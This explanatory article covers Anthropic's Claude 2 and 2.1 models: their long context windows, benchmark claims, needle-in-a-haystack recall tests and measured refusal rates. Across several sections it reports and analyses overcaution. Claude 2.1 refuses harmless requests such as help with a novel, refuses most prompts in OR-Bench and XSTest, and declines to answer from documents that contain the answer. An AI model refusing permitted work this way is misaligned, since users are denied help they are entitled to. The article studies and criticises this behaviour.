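# Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 (2023): long context windows and complaints of overrefusal

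## What Anthropic released in 2023 and what it claimed

Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 are large language models, programs that write text by predicting how it continues. The American company Anthropic released them in July and November 2023, and they were its main models until it released the Claude 3 family in March 2024. It also released a smaller and cheaper model, Claude Instant 1.2, in August 2023. Anthropic said that Claude 2 and 2.1 could read whole books and were more honest and safer than their predecessors. But outside testers soon found that the models missed facts in long documents, and users complained that they refused harmless requests.

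TIME reported in July 2023 that the siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which they thought was becoming too commercial. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets it pursue social aims as well as profit, and it describes itself as an AI safety and research company. Its leaders argue that anyone who wants to make powerful AI safe has to build it in order to study it, so a new Claude was both a product and a test of that argument.

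### Terms and training methods

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a Claude token at about 3.5 English characters, which is roughly three quarters of a word in running text. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It works as a kind of short-term memory, separate from the text developers used to train the model. If a contract fits in the window, the model can use its exact wording to answer, but it must reproduce anything outside the window from training or do without it.

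A hallucination is a false statement, or a reference to something that does not exist, presented as fact by a model. A demurral is a response that expresses uncertainty or a lack of knowledge. Overrefusal is declining a harmless request as if it were harmful. Demurrals and refusals both leave the user without an answer, but demurrals reflect gaps in knowledge rather than limits on what the model will help with. Anthropic's honesty claim for Claude 2.1 concerned demurrals, while users complained mostly about refusals.

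A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The resulting base model is poor at following instructions, so developers train it further. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards answers that people prefer. People rank two or more answers to the same prompt, and the developers use the rankings to train a second model, the preference model, to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

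Anthropic's addition is constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback that an AI gives by following written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described two stages in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that invite harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model complied. They then told it to criticise its answer against one of the principles and rewrite it, and they repeated this with further principles drawn at random. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI chose the one that better fitted a principle. They trained the preference model on these choices instead of human judgements about harm, but kept human judgements about helpfulness. The constitution had about ten principles,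 whereas RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels.

Bai and colleagues intended the method partly to reduce refusals. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human judgements of harm, often declined to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasiveness. The new assistant was supposed to refuse unethical requests and explain why, and crowdworkers preferred it to assistants trained on the human judgements of harm. These were research models from 2022, however, so the result does not by itself show how Claude 2 behaved.

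TIME reported that Anthropic used both methods for Claude 2, with a constitution that borrows from the United Nations' declaration of human rights. This kind of training involves a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Daniela Amodei, the company made several versions of Claude 2 and then chose the one that best met its needs, so how readily the model refused was partly Anthropic's choice.

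### The first Claude and the 100,000-token window

Anthropic opened its models to customers on 14 March 2023, after some months of closed testing with partners such as Notion and DuckDuckGo. *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes two versions: Claude, the stronger model, and Claude Instant, which was lighter, faster and cheaper. Businesses had to request access. The public could use Claude through Quora's chat app, Poe, but Anthropic's own chat page had a waiting list. An Anthropic spokesperson told VentureBeat that tens of thousands of people had joined it.

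In *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (11 May 2023), Anthropic announced the change that made Claude well known, enlarging its context window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words. Customers could use the larger window through the company's application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its replies. Anthropic's staff tested it by loading all of *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens) into Claude Instant, with one line changed to say that Mr. Carraway was a software engineer at Anthropic. When they asked what was different, the model answered correctly in 22 seconds. Anthropic estimated that a person would need around five hours just to read 100,000 tokens. The demonstration showed that the window worked but gave little evidence of how reliably, because it was a single trial and a software engineer is easy to notice in a novel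 from 1925.

### Claude 2

Two months later, on 11 July, Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) announced the release of Claude 1.3's successor and the launch of claude.ai, a free public beta website where anyone in the United States or the United Kingdom could use the model. Businesses could use Claude 2 through the API at the same price as Claude 1.3. Anthropic's *Model Pricing* (2023) listed the July rates as $11.02 per million tokens of input and $32.68 per million tokens of output. Filling the 100,000-token window once therefore cost about $1.10, not counting output.

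Claude 2's context window was the same size as in May, but its responses could be longer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot* (2023) reports that it could write about 3,000 words at once, up from about 400 for Claude 1.3. Its training data extended into early 2023. Visitors to claude.ai could upload files, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *12th July 2023*, described uploading a text of 34,000 tokens and getting "a workable summary".

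Anthropic supported its claim of a better model with scores on three tests:

- The bar exam is the examination that American lawyers must pass before they may practise. On its multiple-choice section Claude 2 scored 76.5%, up from 73.0% for Claude 1.3.
- HumanEval measures programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its 164 problems by hand so that models could not have seen the solutions online. Each gives the model a short description of a function to write in the language Python, and a solution counts only if it passes a set of automatic checks, 7.7 per problem on average. Claude 2 scored 71.2%, Claude 1.3 56.0%.
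- GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, assembled to test reasoning in several steps. Claude 2 reached 88.0%, Claude 1.3 85.2%.

TIME called the improvement marginal except in coding, which is fair. Claude 2 solved about 25 more of the 164 coding problems, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the magazine that this gain alone would be very valuable. The other two gains are around three points each. Anthropic also tested Claude 2 on the GRE, the admissions test for American graduate schools, where it scored above the 90th percentile in reading and writing and near the median in quantitative reasoning. The comparison with human applicants slightly favors the model, since Anthropic gave it sample questions and prompted it to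 reason step by step.

The three benchmarks measure little of what Anthropic advertised most. Their questions are short and self-contained, so they do not test a long context window, and they do not measure hallucination or refusal. On safety, Anthropic cited its own test, in which Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts. The company also said that no model is immune to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and advised against using Claude where physical or mental health is at stake.

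### Claude Instant 1.2 and the paid plan

Anthropic updated its cheaper line, Claude Instant, on 9 August. It said in *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2* (2023) that the new version incorporated the strengths of Claude 2, gave longer and better structured answers, and was better at extracting quotations. The model scored 58.7% on the coding test, against 52.8% for Instant 1.1, and 86.7% on GSM8K, against 80.9%. Anthropic also reported that the model hallucinated less and resisted jailbreaks better. Only businesses could get it, through the API, and Maginative, a technology news site, noted that API access was still by invitation.

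Claude Instant 1.2's scores compare better with those of the larger models than Anthropic suggested in its announcement. Assuming the company ran the tests the same way each time, Claude Instant 1.2 beat Claude 1.3, the flagship until July, in both coding and mathematics. In mathematics it came within 1.3 points of Claude 2, at about a seventh of the price for prompts and a sixth for completions. Claude 2's higher price was easier to justify for coding, where it led by 12.5 points.

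Anthropic launched Claude Pro, a paid plan for claude.ai, on 7 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Pro, a paid subscription for its generative AI chatbot* (2023). For $20 a month in the United States or £18 in the United Kingdom, it offered subscribers five times as much use of Claude 2 as the free tier allowed, priority during heavy traffic and early access to new features.

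### Claude 2.1

On 21 November 2023, Anthropic released Claude 2.1, which doubled the context window to 200,000 tokens, about 150,000 words or more than 500 pages (*Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023). The new model replaced Claude 2 for everyone on claude.ai, but only Claude Pro subscribers could use the full window there, so the subscription mattered more than before. Developers could use the model through the API. Anthropic warned that the model might take a few minutes to process very long inputs. OpenAI had meanwhile released a model with a 128,000-token window, and Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, welcomed the doubling as putting Claude back in the lead.

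Anthropic also gave developers system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a role, tone or format for the whole conversation. Willison had missed this feature in Claude and welcomed it. Tool use, in beta, let the model call outside software. A developer describes the available functions, such as a calculator or a database search, and the model decides which one a request needs and carries out the action. Willison noted that only a very limited set of partners could try tool use. The new Workbench was a page where developers could test and revise prompts.

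Prices fell at the same time. The later edition of Anthropic's *Model Pricing*, which includes Claude 2.1, lists both large models at about 27% below the July rates and Claude Instant at least 50% below.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | July 2023, per million tokens (prompt / completion) | After the release of 2.1 (prompt / completion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 100,000 | $1.63 / $5.51 | $0.80 / $2.40 |
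| Claude 2 | 100,000 | $11.02 / $32.68 | $8.00 / $24.00 |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | not yet released | $8.00 / $24.00 |

Claude 2.1 was closely related to Claude 2. The *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* states that it was "not a new base model", and for that reason Anthropic published a two-page supplement to the earlier model card, the document that reports a model's training and test results. Anthropic had already trained Claude 2 for a window of 200,000 tokens but launched it that summer with 100,000. Claude 2.1 made the full window available in November. Anthropic had also worked on making the model use it properly, because in the first implementation models sometimes missed information in the middle of a text. On its price list, Anthropic described the new version as "Same performance as Claude 2" with far fewer hallucinations.

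Anthropic wrote that users had asked for larger context windows and more accurate work on long texts. They could now give Claude an entire codebase, a company's stock-market filing or the *Iliad*, and have it summarise, answer questions or compare documents. Anthropic also claimed that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0, chiefly because it was more likely to decline to answer when it would otherwise have been wrong. On questions about long documents, the company reported, the new model gave 30% fewer incorrect answers and was three to four times less likely to wrongly conclude that a document supported a claim. Anthropic argued that businesses could therefore build on the model with more trust.

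Anthropic based its claim of safer answers on its internal harmlessness test for Claude 2 and a similar test for Claude Instant 1.2, both released that summer. The appendix for Claude 2.1 has new results on honesty and on recall from long texts, but none on harmlessness or refusals. Anthropic wrote there that the model remained similar to Claude 2 in most other respects. All the figures on honesty and safety came from the company's own evaluations.

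Claude 2.1 was the flagship for a little over three months. The *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the next family, matched or outperformed Claude 2 on most text-only tasks. The older models remained available to developers until Anthropic retired them. *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates as 6 November 2024 for Claude Instant 1.2 and the Claude 1 models, and 21 July 2025, after six months' notice, for Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Requests to retired models fail on Anthropic's own platforms, so outside researchers can no longer use those platforms to rerun the tests that made these models controversial.

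## Whether the long context window and the accuracy claims held up

A model can accept 100,000 tokens and still overlook much of what they contain. Anthropic's July scores for Claude 2 did not measure this, but in September the company published a recall experiment in its advice to customers, *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023).

### Anthropic's recall experiment

Anthropic's staff took the 13 July 2023 issue of a daily government publication that records the business of many departments. They chose this issue because Claude's training data ended earlier, so the model was unlikely to know the contents. They cut it into sections and had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each, with one right answer and three wrong ones. For each question, they then joined random sections into a new document of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens, with the relevant section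 at the beginning, middle or end.

Most of the runs used Claude Instant 1.2, because Claude 2 was already good at the task and had little room to improve. Claude Instant answered about 90% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant section, and Anthropic discarded the rest as too hard. When given a random section without the answer, it still got 34% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so it must have answered some questions from general knowledge or clues in the wording.

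Anthropic compared four prompting strategies. One asked only the question. The other three added examples of correctly answered questions: two on general knowledge, two about other parts of the same document, or five about other parts of it. Anthropic ran each strategy with and without a scratchpad, where the model copies out relevant quotations before it answers. The scratchpad improved accuracy in every comparison but made responses slightly slower. Examples from the same document also helped, and five helped more than two, but the general-knowledge examples made no difference. Recall of passages at the very end of the document sometimes got worse, possibly because the added examples pushed those passages further from the question.

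Anthropic ran Claude 2 only with the plain prompt and with the strategy that had worked best for Claude Instant. Its accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.961, which means that its error rate fell from 6.1% to 3.9%:

(0.061 − 0.039) ÷ 0.061 ≈ 0.36

Anthropic described this as 36% fewer errors. It is also 22 fewer mistakes per thousand questions.

Lucky guesses raise both scores a little. If Claude 2 guessed correctly 34% of the time when it failed to find the passage, it found about 91% of the answers with the plain prompt and 94% with the better one. Those are still good results for a nearly full window. But the model could tell from the four options what kind of answer to look for. None of the options was "the document does not say", so the experiment could not have detected a model that found the right passage and then declined to rely on it.

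### Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test

Greg Kamradt, an AI entrepreneur, ran a harder test on Claude 2.1 on 21 November, the day of its release. *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) provides the code and describes the method, which is to place a random statement (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), ask the model to retrieve it, and repeat this at many depths and text lengths. The haystack was made up of essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about startups. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. According to *Claude 2.1 (200K Context Window) Benchmarks*, an account of the test by the software company Bito, Anthropic's part in it was purely logistical.

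Kamradt's results slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover 35 text lengths from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and 35 depths, for 1,225 combinations. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, graded the answers. Accuracy "progressively decreased" as the text grew longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*, the decline began at about 24,000 tokens and became steep above about 90,000, less than half the advertised window. *The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024) reports an overall score of 27%.

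Accounts differ on how well the model recalled facts near the end of the text. The Decoder reported almost 100% accuracy at the beginning and the end. But Durner, in *Claude 2.1*, quotes Kamradt as writing that from about 90,000 tokens "recall at the bottom of the document started to get increasingly worse". Durner also cites a commenter who put recall there at basically zero.

The disagreement probably arises because Kamradt bunched the depths on the chart towards both ends of the text. The deepest is 100%, the very end, and the next is 99.1%, about 1,800 tokens earlier in a text of 200,000 tokens. Bito lists near-perfect recall at the "very top and bottom" and, separately, deterioration at the bottom from about 90,000 tokens. Both can be true if Claude 2.1 reliably found a needle in the last line but, in long texts, missed one a few pages earlier. In shorter texts, recall was better in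 the lower part than in the upper part.

Twenty of the 35 depths lie in the first or last tenth of the text, so the overall score of 27% does not estimate how often the model would find a fact placed at random.

Two weeks earlier, Kamradt had run the same kind of test on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's model with a 128,000-token window. It did better than Claude 2.1, although its recall also degraded, starting above 73,000 tokens. The two companies divide text into tokens differently. In a quick check by Durner, an English legal text took about 12% more tokens in Anthropic's system than in OpenAI's. At that rate, GPT-4 Turbo's window equals about 143,000 of Anthropic's tokens, so Claude 2.1's lead in window size was smaller than it looked.

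Durner also objected to the test itself, because no human checked GPT-4's grading and the needle was unrelated to the essays around it. Durner pointed out that in many uses, a model that ignores irrelevant text is doing what its user wants.

### Anthropic's reply and the 98% result

Anthropic made a similar argument in early December, after rerunning the test and reading the failed answers. In many of them, according to the extracts in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*, Claude 2.1 had replied that it could find no "definitive answer" to the question in the text, rather than naming a wrong activity.

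Anthropic attributed these failures to how it trained Claude 2.1. The training data was meant to reduce inaccuracies, and it included examples of not answering when a document lacks "enough information to justify that answer", as quoted in AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*. A single out-of-place sentence about sandwiches in a set of essays on startups is weak evidence by that standard.

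The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes a second example from Anthropic. Anthropic's staff inserted a line into the middle of a legal text. The line declared 21 November, the date of Kamradt's test, to be "National Needle Hunting Day". Claude 2.1 would not recognise the holiday when a user asked about it. The model did much better when Anthropic asked about a detail that was originally in the document.

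Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's accuracy on Kamradt's test from 27% to 98% by starting the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) shows this phrase at the very end of the prompt, after the marker that opens the model's turn. Once the answer starts with those words, the model is far more likely to continue with a quotation than with an apology for not knowing. People using a chat page cannot write the start of the model's answer, but they can ask the model to begin with the phrase, which The Decoder expected to have a similar effect.

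The phrase contains no information about San Francisco and no hint of where the needle is, so it could not have helped Claude 2.1 if the model had been unable to access the needle. The model must therefore have been able to access it at almost every length and depth, and most of the failures in the original test, which had a 73% failure rate, do not show that the long window was defective.

Anthropic repeated the result on more varied material in March 2024. The test in *The Claude 3 Model Family* used 30 different needles and added a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. With the set phrase in the prompt, Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5% over all lengths and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens, where it slightly outscored two of the three new Claude 3 models. Anthropic said the phrase improves recall "by reducing refusals", meaning the same reluctance to answer.

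An outside test by Dhinakaran and Jolley found a smaller effect. They used a random number as the needle, changed it on every run and searched the model's output for it. Adding the phrase cut the misses from 165 to 74, a drop of 55%, but they could not reproduce the 98% result.

Their result also shows that the sloppy wording of Kamradt's test cannot have been the main cause of Claude 2.1's poor performance. A post on flyingpenguin complained that the original needle named the "best" thing to do while the question asked for the "most fun". It argued that amputation may be the best thing to do but nobody would call it fun, so a careful model was right to balk. A number isn't ambiguous in that way, and without the phrase Claude 2.1 still did about as badly as in Kamradt's test, again mostly in long texts with the needle near the beginning.

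The same post accused Anthropic of unfairly changing the test by accepting a "relevant" sentence in place of an answer. The criticism is partly fair, because quoting a sentence is not the same as asserting that it is true. But Kamradt set out to measure retrieval, and returning the right sentence is successful retrieval.

Claude 2.1 usually answered from the same sentence in short texts and at the very top of long ones, so caution about stray sentences does not explain everything either. Length and position also mattered, perhaps because they affected how strongly the model registered the needle. The phrase may also have improved the search itself, since it directs the model to look for one sentence, much as the scratchpad did in September. In *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users distinguished reluctance to answer from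 failure to retrieve, and one said that nobody can tell them apart without looking inside the model.

The 98% comes only from texts that contained the answer, but in ordinary use people ask questions without knowing whether the document answers them. When it doesn't, the phrase still commits the model to producing a "most relevant sentence", and a participant in the forum thread warned that this kind of priming can lead to hallucinations. The Decoder also thought it unclear whether the phrase solved the problem in general or only in the tested scenario. An out-of-place sentence can also be the one the reader needs. A lawyer reading a long contract may be looking for exactly the clause that does not belong there, and with a plain prompt Claude 2.1 was liable to report that the document did not settle the matter.

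### The claim of half as many false statements

Anthropic's other main claim for Claude 2.1, that it made half as many false statements as its predecessor, rested on the same caution. To test honesty, Anthropic compiled 150 open-ended factual questions on a wide range of subjects, which the model had to answer from memory. Many were so obscure that the company did not expect a language model to get them right. The scoring rubric separated wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty. In one of Anthropic's examples, which asks for the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, answering Montero counts as a false statement, but saying "I'm not sure" does not.

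An invented example shows what such a result can mean. Suppose three models answer 150 questions:

| Invented model | Correct | False | Demurrals | Correct answers as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| New | 60 | 30 | 60 | 67% |
| New, overcautious | 45 | 30 | 75 | 60% |

The new model makes half as many false statements as the old one because it admits uncertainty on 30 questions that the old one got wrong. It gives no more correct answers, but this is still a real gain for users, because two in three of the answers it does give are right, up from one in two. The overcautious model also halves its false statements, but it withholds 15 answers that it would have got right. A headline figure that counts only false statements would be the same for both new models.

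Anthropic acknowledged this tradeoff in the Claude 3 model card, writing that models that often say they do not know make fewer mistakes but also decline some borderline questions they would have answered correctly. The card includes an example in which Claude 2.1 declines a question that Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, answers correctly. To check that its models were not declining too much, Anthropic also tested them on about 60 easier questions, and all of them scored almost perfectly. Claude 2.1's extra caution probably deprived users of few correct answers about common facts and more about obscure ones.

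Claude 3 Opus also provides an example of improved knowledge. On questions that each required several related facts, it answered 62.8% correctly, compared with 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and gave about half as many wrong answers. For Claude 2.1, Anthropic emphasised the model's tendency to decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. A large gain in knowledge would have been surprising because Claude 2.1 was not built on a new base model.

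Anthropic announced the result in the launch post as a twofold decrease in "hallucination rates". But in the appendix it listed the test under factual accuracy and reserved the word "hallucination" for cases such as summarising a document that nobody has supplied. It gave no figure for those cases. Anthropic had also picked the test questions to expose known weaknesses, so the halving does not show how often the model misinformed people who asked easier questions.

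### Answers about documents

Anthropic tested accuracy on supplied documents separately. In these tests, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2 and wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim only a quarter to a third as often. These are the most important figures for a business that wants to ask questions about its own contracts or reports, but Anthropic described the evaluations behind them as still in early development.

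Greater caution could also account for much of this gain. A model that more readily concludes "the document does not support this" will make fewer false findings of support, but it will also reject more claims that the document does support. Kamradt's test measured the second kind of error, because the answer was in the text every time. Claude 2.1 often said that it was not. Anthropic explained that training against inaccuracy had made the model less willing to rely on a stray sentence. By that account, the training that improved the model's honesty results also contributed to its bad publicity.

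The QuALITY benchmark gives some idea of how much the model's reading had improved, because declining to answer earns no credit. It consists of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens, written so that people who only skim the story tend to fail. In Anthropic's results, Claude 2.1 scored 82.8% and Claude 2.0 scored 80.5%. When the prompt included a worked example, they scored 85.5% and 84.3%. Claude 2.1 therefore made 12% fewer errors without the example and 8% fewer with it, which is modest compared with the 30% reduction. However, the stories are far shorter than the context window, and the two tests may differ in other ways.

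### Long-context recall since 2023

Needle tests soon became so easy that they no longer separated the best models. Claude 3 Opus averaged 99.4% in March 2024. In one run it quoted the planted sentence about pizza toppings, then added that the sentence seemed out of place and might be a joke or a test. This served the user better than Claude 2.1's reluctance to answer, because it gave both the answer and the reason to doubt it.

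Willison noted in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 could now take a million tokens, five times the limit of Claude 2.1. In March 2026 he noted that Anthropic had stopped charging extra for prompts of that length on its newer models. But Chroma's 2025 report *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, scored almost perfectly on needle tests yet became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as repeating words.

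## Whether the models refused too much, and why 2.1 ranked lower

Anthropic claimed that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses, based on an automated test that scored the models' answers to harmful prompts. Anthropic said its staff also regularly check the results by hand. But a test made up only of harmful prompts cannot detect overrefusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

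### What human raters made of Claude 2

Anthropic also had people compare the two models' answers, and it published the outcome in the model card for Claude 2. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. For a lead of d points, the formula is:

share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude 2 scored 46 points higher than Claude 1.3 on helpfulness and 35 points higher on honesty, but 4 points lower on harmlessness. By the formula, raters would find its answer more helpful in 57% of comparisons, more honest in 55% and less harmful in 49%. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile written for business customers, describes Claude 2 as "marginally less harmless" based on these scores. It adds that the scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic had not compared Claude 1.3 with any other company's model in this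 way.

Claude 2 could do slightly worse in the human ratings and much better on the automated test if harmful answers were already rare. Suppose Claude 1.3 gave a harmful answer to 4 prompts in 100 and Claude 2 to 2. Raters would see two harmless answers to at least 94 of the prompts, and small differences in tone or detail would decide their choice. Given the helpfulness score, Claude 2 is also unlikely to have refused far more of the raters' requests than Claude 1.3 did, since people rarely find a refusal helpful.

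Claude 2's results on a test of social bias hinted at overrefusal. The test asks questions about people from different groups, each with a short passage. Some passages leave the answer open, and the model should say so. Others state the answer, for example by naming which of two people stole a wallet, so refusing to answer avoids a stereotype but is wrong. Claude 2 gave fewer stereotyped answers than Anthropic's earlier models, but it was less accurate when the passage stated the answer. Anthropic suspected that it was refusing some of these questions.

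### How safety training can produce overrefusal

Developers can cause overrefusal without wanting it, if their training penalises harmful answers more reliably than needless refusals. Suppose that a request has probability p of being harmful, that a harmful answer costs the model a penalty H, and that a needless refusal costs it N. The expected penalty is pH for answering and (1 − p)N for refusing, so training favours refusal when:

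p > N ÷ (N + H)

With H = 9 and N = 1, the threshold is 10%. The model learns to refuse requests that have an 11% chance of being harmful, even though 89 in 100 of them are harmless. If raters catch every harmful answer but mark down only one needless refusal in three, the average penalty for a needless refusal falls to a third, and the threshold drops to about 3.6%. A language model doesn't calculate this threshold, but training pushes its behaviour in this direction.

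Anthropic had designed constitutional AI partly to undo the evasiveness that its crowdworkers rewarded, but some of the method's principles favour refusals. TIME quoted one that favours whichever response is "less existentially risky for the human race", and a refusal is seldom the riskier response. Human judgements of helpfulness had to offset this preference for refusals.

### What users reported

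Gizmodo found Claude 2 hard to test at its release because it refused so much. The model would not make up bullying nicknames. An earlier version had answered a question from the AI researcher Dan Elton about making a chemical, but Claude 2 declined it. Gizmodo also wrote that Claude 2 "flat out refuses" to write poetry, which older versions could do. Only the poetry is a clear case of overrefusal, because many people would want a chatbot to stay out of bullying and Anthropic had trained the model to be wary of dangerous chemistry. A handful of attempts cannot show how often other users met the same refusals.

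The complaints about Claude 2.1 are better documented, because Anthropic accepted them. It built an internal test from prompts in customer and user feedback, and wrote in March 2024 that Claude 2.1 had shown "a tendency to unnecessarily refuse to answer harmless prompts" on this test. When a user asked for help with a science fiction novel, for example, Claude 2.1 declined on ethical grounds, while Claude 3 Opus outlined a structure for the book. Anthropic had some reason to stress Claude 2.1's faults because it was launching Claude 3, but it also published figures from tests that outsiders had designed.

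### Measured refusal rates

XSTest is a set of harmless prompts written by hand to sound harmful, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Anthropic ran about two hundred of them and found that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1%, compared with 9% for Claude 3 Opus. The two smaller Claude 3 models refused more than Opus did.

Anthropic's other test used Wildchat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, which makes it a better guide to everyday use. Wildchat includes both harmless requests and toxic ones that a model should refuse, so it also shows whether a model has cut its needless refusals simply by refusing less of everything. The refusal rate on harmless Wildchat prompts fell by about half from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3, and Anthropic reported that the new models still recognised real harm.

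Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm, and then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that a cautious model might still reject. One example is a question about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed.

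Claude 2.1 refused 73% of these prompts. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, refused 49%. Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the prompts that passed the vote were truly harmful, far too few to explain the result. They counted refusals in the full set by searching for typical refusal phrases. When they checked this method on two other models, it differed from GPT-4's judgement by 2.4% or less.

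They also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts that several of the largest or newest models had rejected. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of them, the highest rate of the 32 models tested.

| Model | Share of hard prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 96.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 version | 57.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 38.4% |
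| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 12.7% |

Selecting prompts that models had refused inflates these rates, and Cui and colleagues consider the full set the better indicator for normal use. Even the 73% comes from prompts written to provoke refusals, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary requests that Claude 2.1 refused. Claude 2.1 did badly in the comparison with other models, which is more informative.

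The same caution protected against misuse. On a separate set of 600 toxic prompts, the Claude models were among the most likely to refuse. Across all the models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89), but the tradeoff varied by model. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, it rejected around 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones. With the same kind of instruction, Mistral Large rejected around 20% more toxic prompts and 10% more harmless ones. Some overrefusal may be unavoidable in a cautious model, but Claude 2.1 refused more safe prompts than it had to.

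Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly commentary on AI, suspected in July 2023 that Claude went overboard on harmlessness largely because of how Anthropic had implemented constitutional AI. He had not yet tried Claude 2. Later results make it unlikely that the method itself was to blame. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF and without Anthropic's constitution, refused almost as many of the hard prompts. Anthropic kept constitutional AI for Claude 3, with mostly the same principles, and needless refusals fell. But Mowshowitz suspected the implementation, which Anthropic may have changed by then.

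### Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena

Overrefusal is also a popular explanation for the models' decline on Chatbot Arena, a public site run by the research group LMSYS. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie before learning the models' names. LMSYS uses all the votes to compute a rating for each model, on the same scale as the Elo ratings above. A model with a 28-point lead is expected to win 54% of the time.

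When Credo AI wrote its profile in July 2023, Claude 1.3 and the small Claude Instant were second and third on the leaderboard, and Claude 2 had not yet entered. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 gave Claude 2.1 a rating of 1118, against 1112 for the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1108 for the first Claude Instant. With a six-point lead, Claude 2.1 would be expected to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 51% of the time, so voters saw almost no difference between Anthropic's flagship and OpenAI's cheaper model. GPT-4 Turbo was rated 99 points above Claude 2.1.

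*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared all three generations of Claude using 213,576 votes. It gave each model a range of possible ranks to allow for chance.

| Model | Range of possible ranks |
|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 3–8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 3–14 |
| Claude 2.1 | 6–18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 6–18 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 6–19 |

The gap between Claude 1 and Claude 2.1 is not just noise, even though the three models' rank ranges overlap. Chiang and colleagues calculate a model's best possible rank as one more than the number of rivals whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Claude 2.1 could rank no higher than sixth, so five rivals were clearly ahead of it. These must be the five whose intervals have the highest lower ends, which are also the five with the best worst-case ranks: three versions of GPT-4, Mistral Medium and Claude 1. Claude 2.0's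 interval overlaps those of both Claude 1 and Claude 2.1, so neither the drop from 1 to 2.0 nor the drop from 2.0 to 2.1 is certain on its own.

Confidence intervals account for chance in the votes but not for changes in who votes or what they ask. In December, LMSYS raised the possibility that such changes had affected GPT-4's ratings, which were 1201 for the March 2023 version and 1152 for the June version. The site's users might have changed over the summer, and the older version had never faced the newer competitors. LMSYS put the March version back online, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, so changing voters probably don't fully explain its lead. LMSYS did not report a similar check on Claude 1, so changing voters may still explain part of that model's lead. The GPT-4 ratings also show that Anthropic was not the only company whose newer model ranked below an older one.

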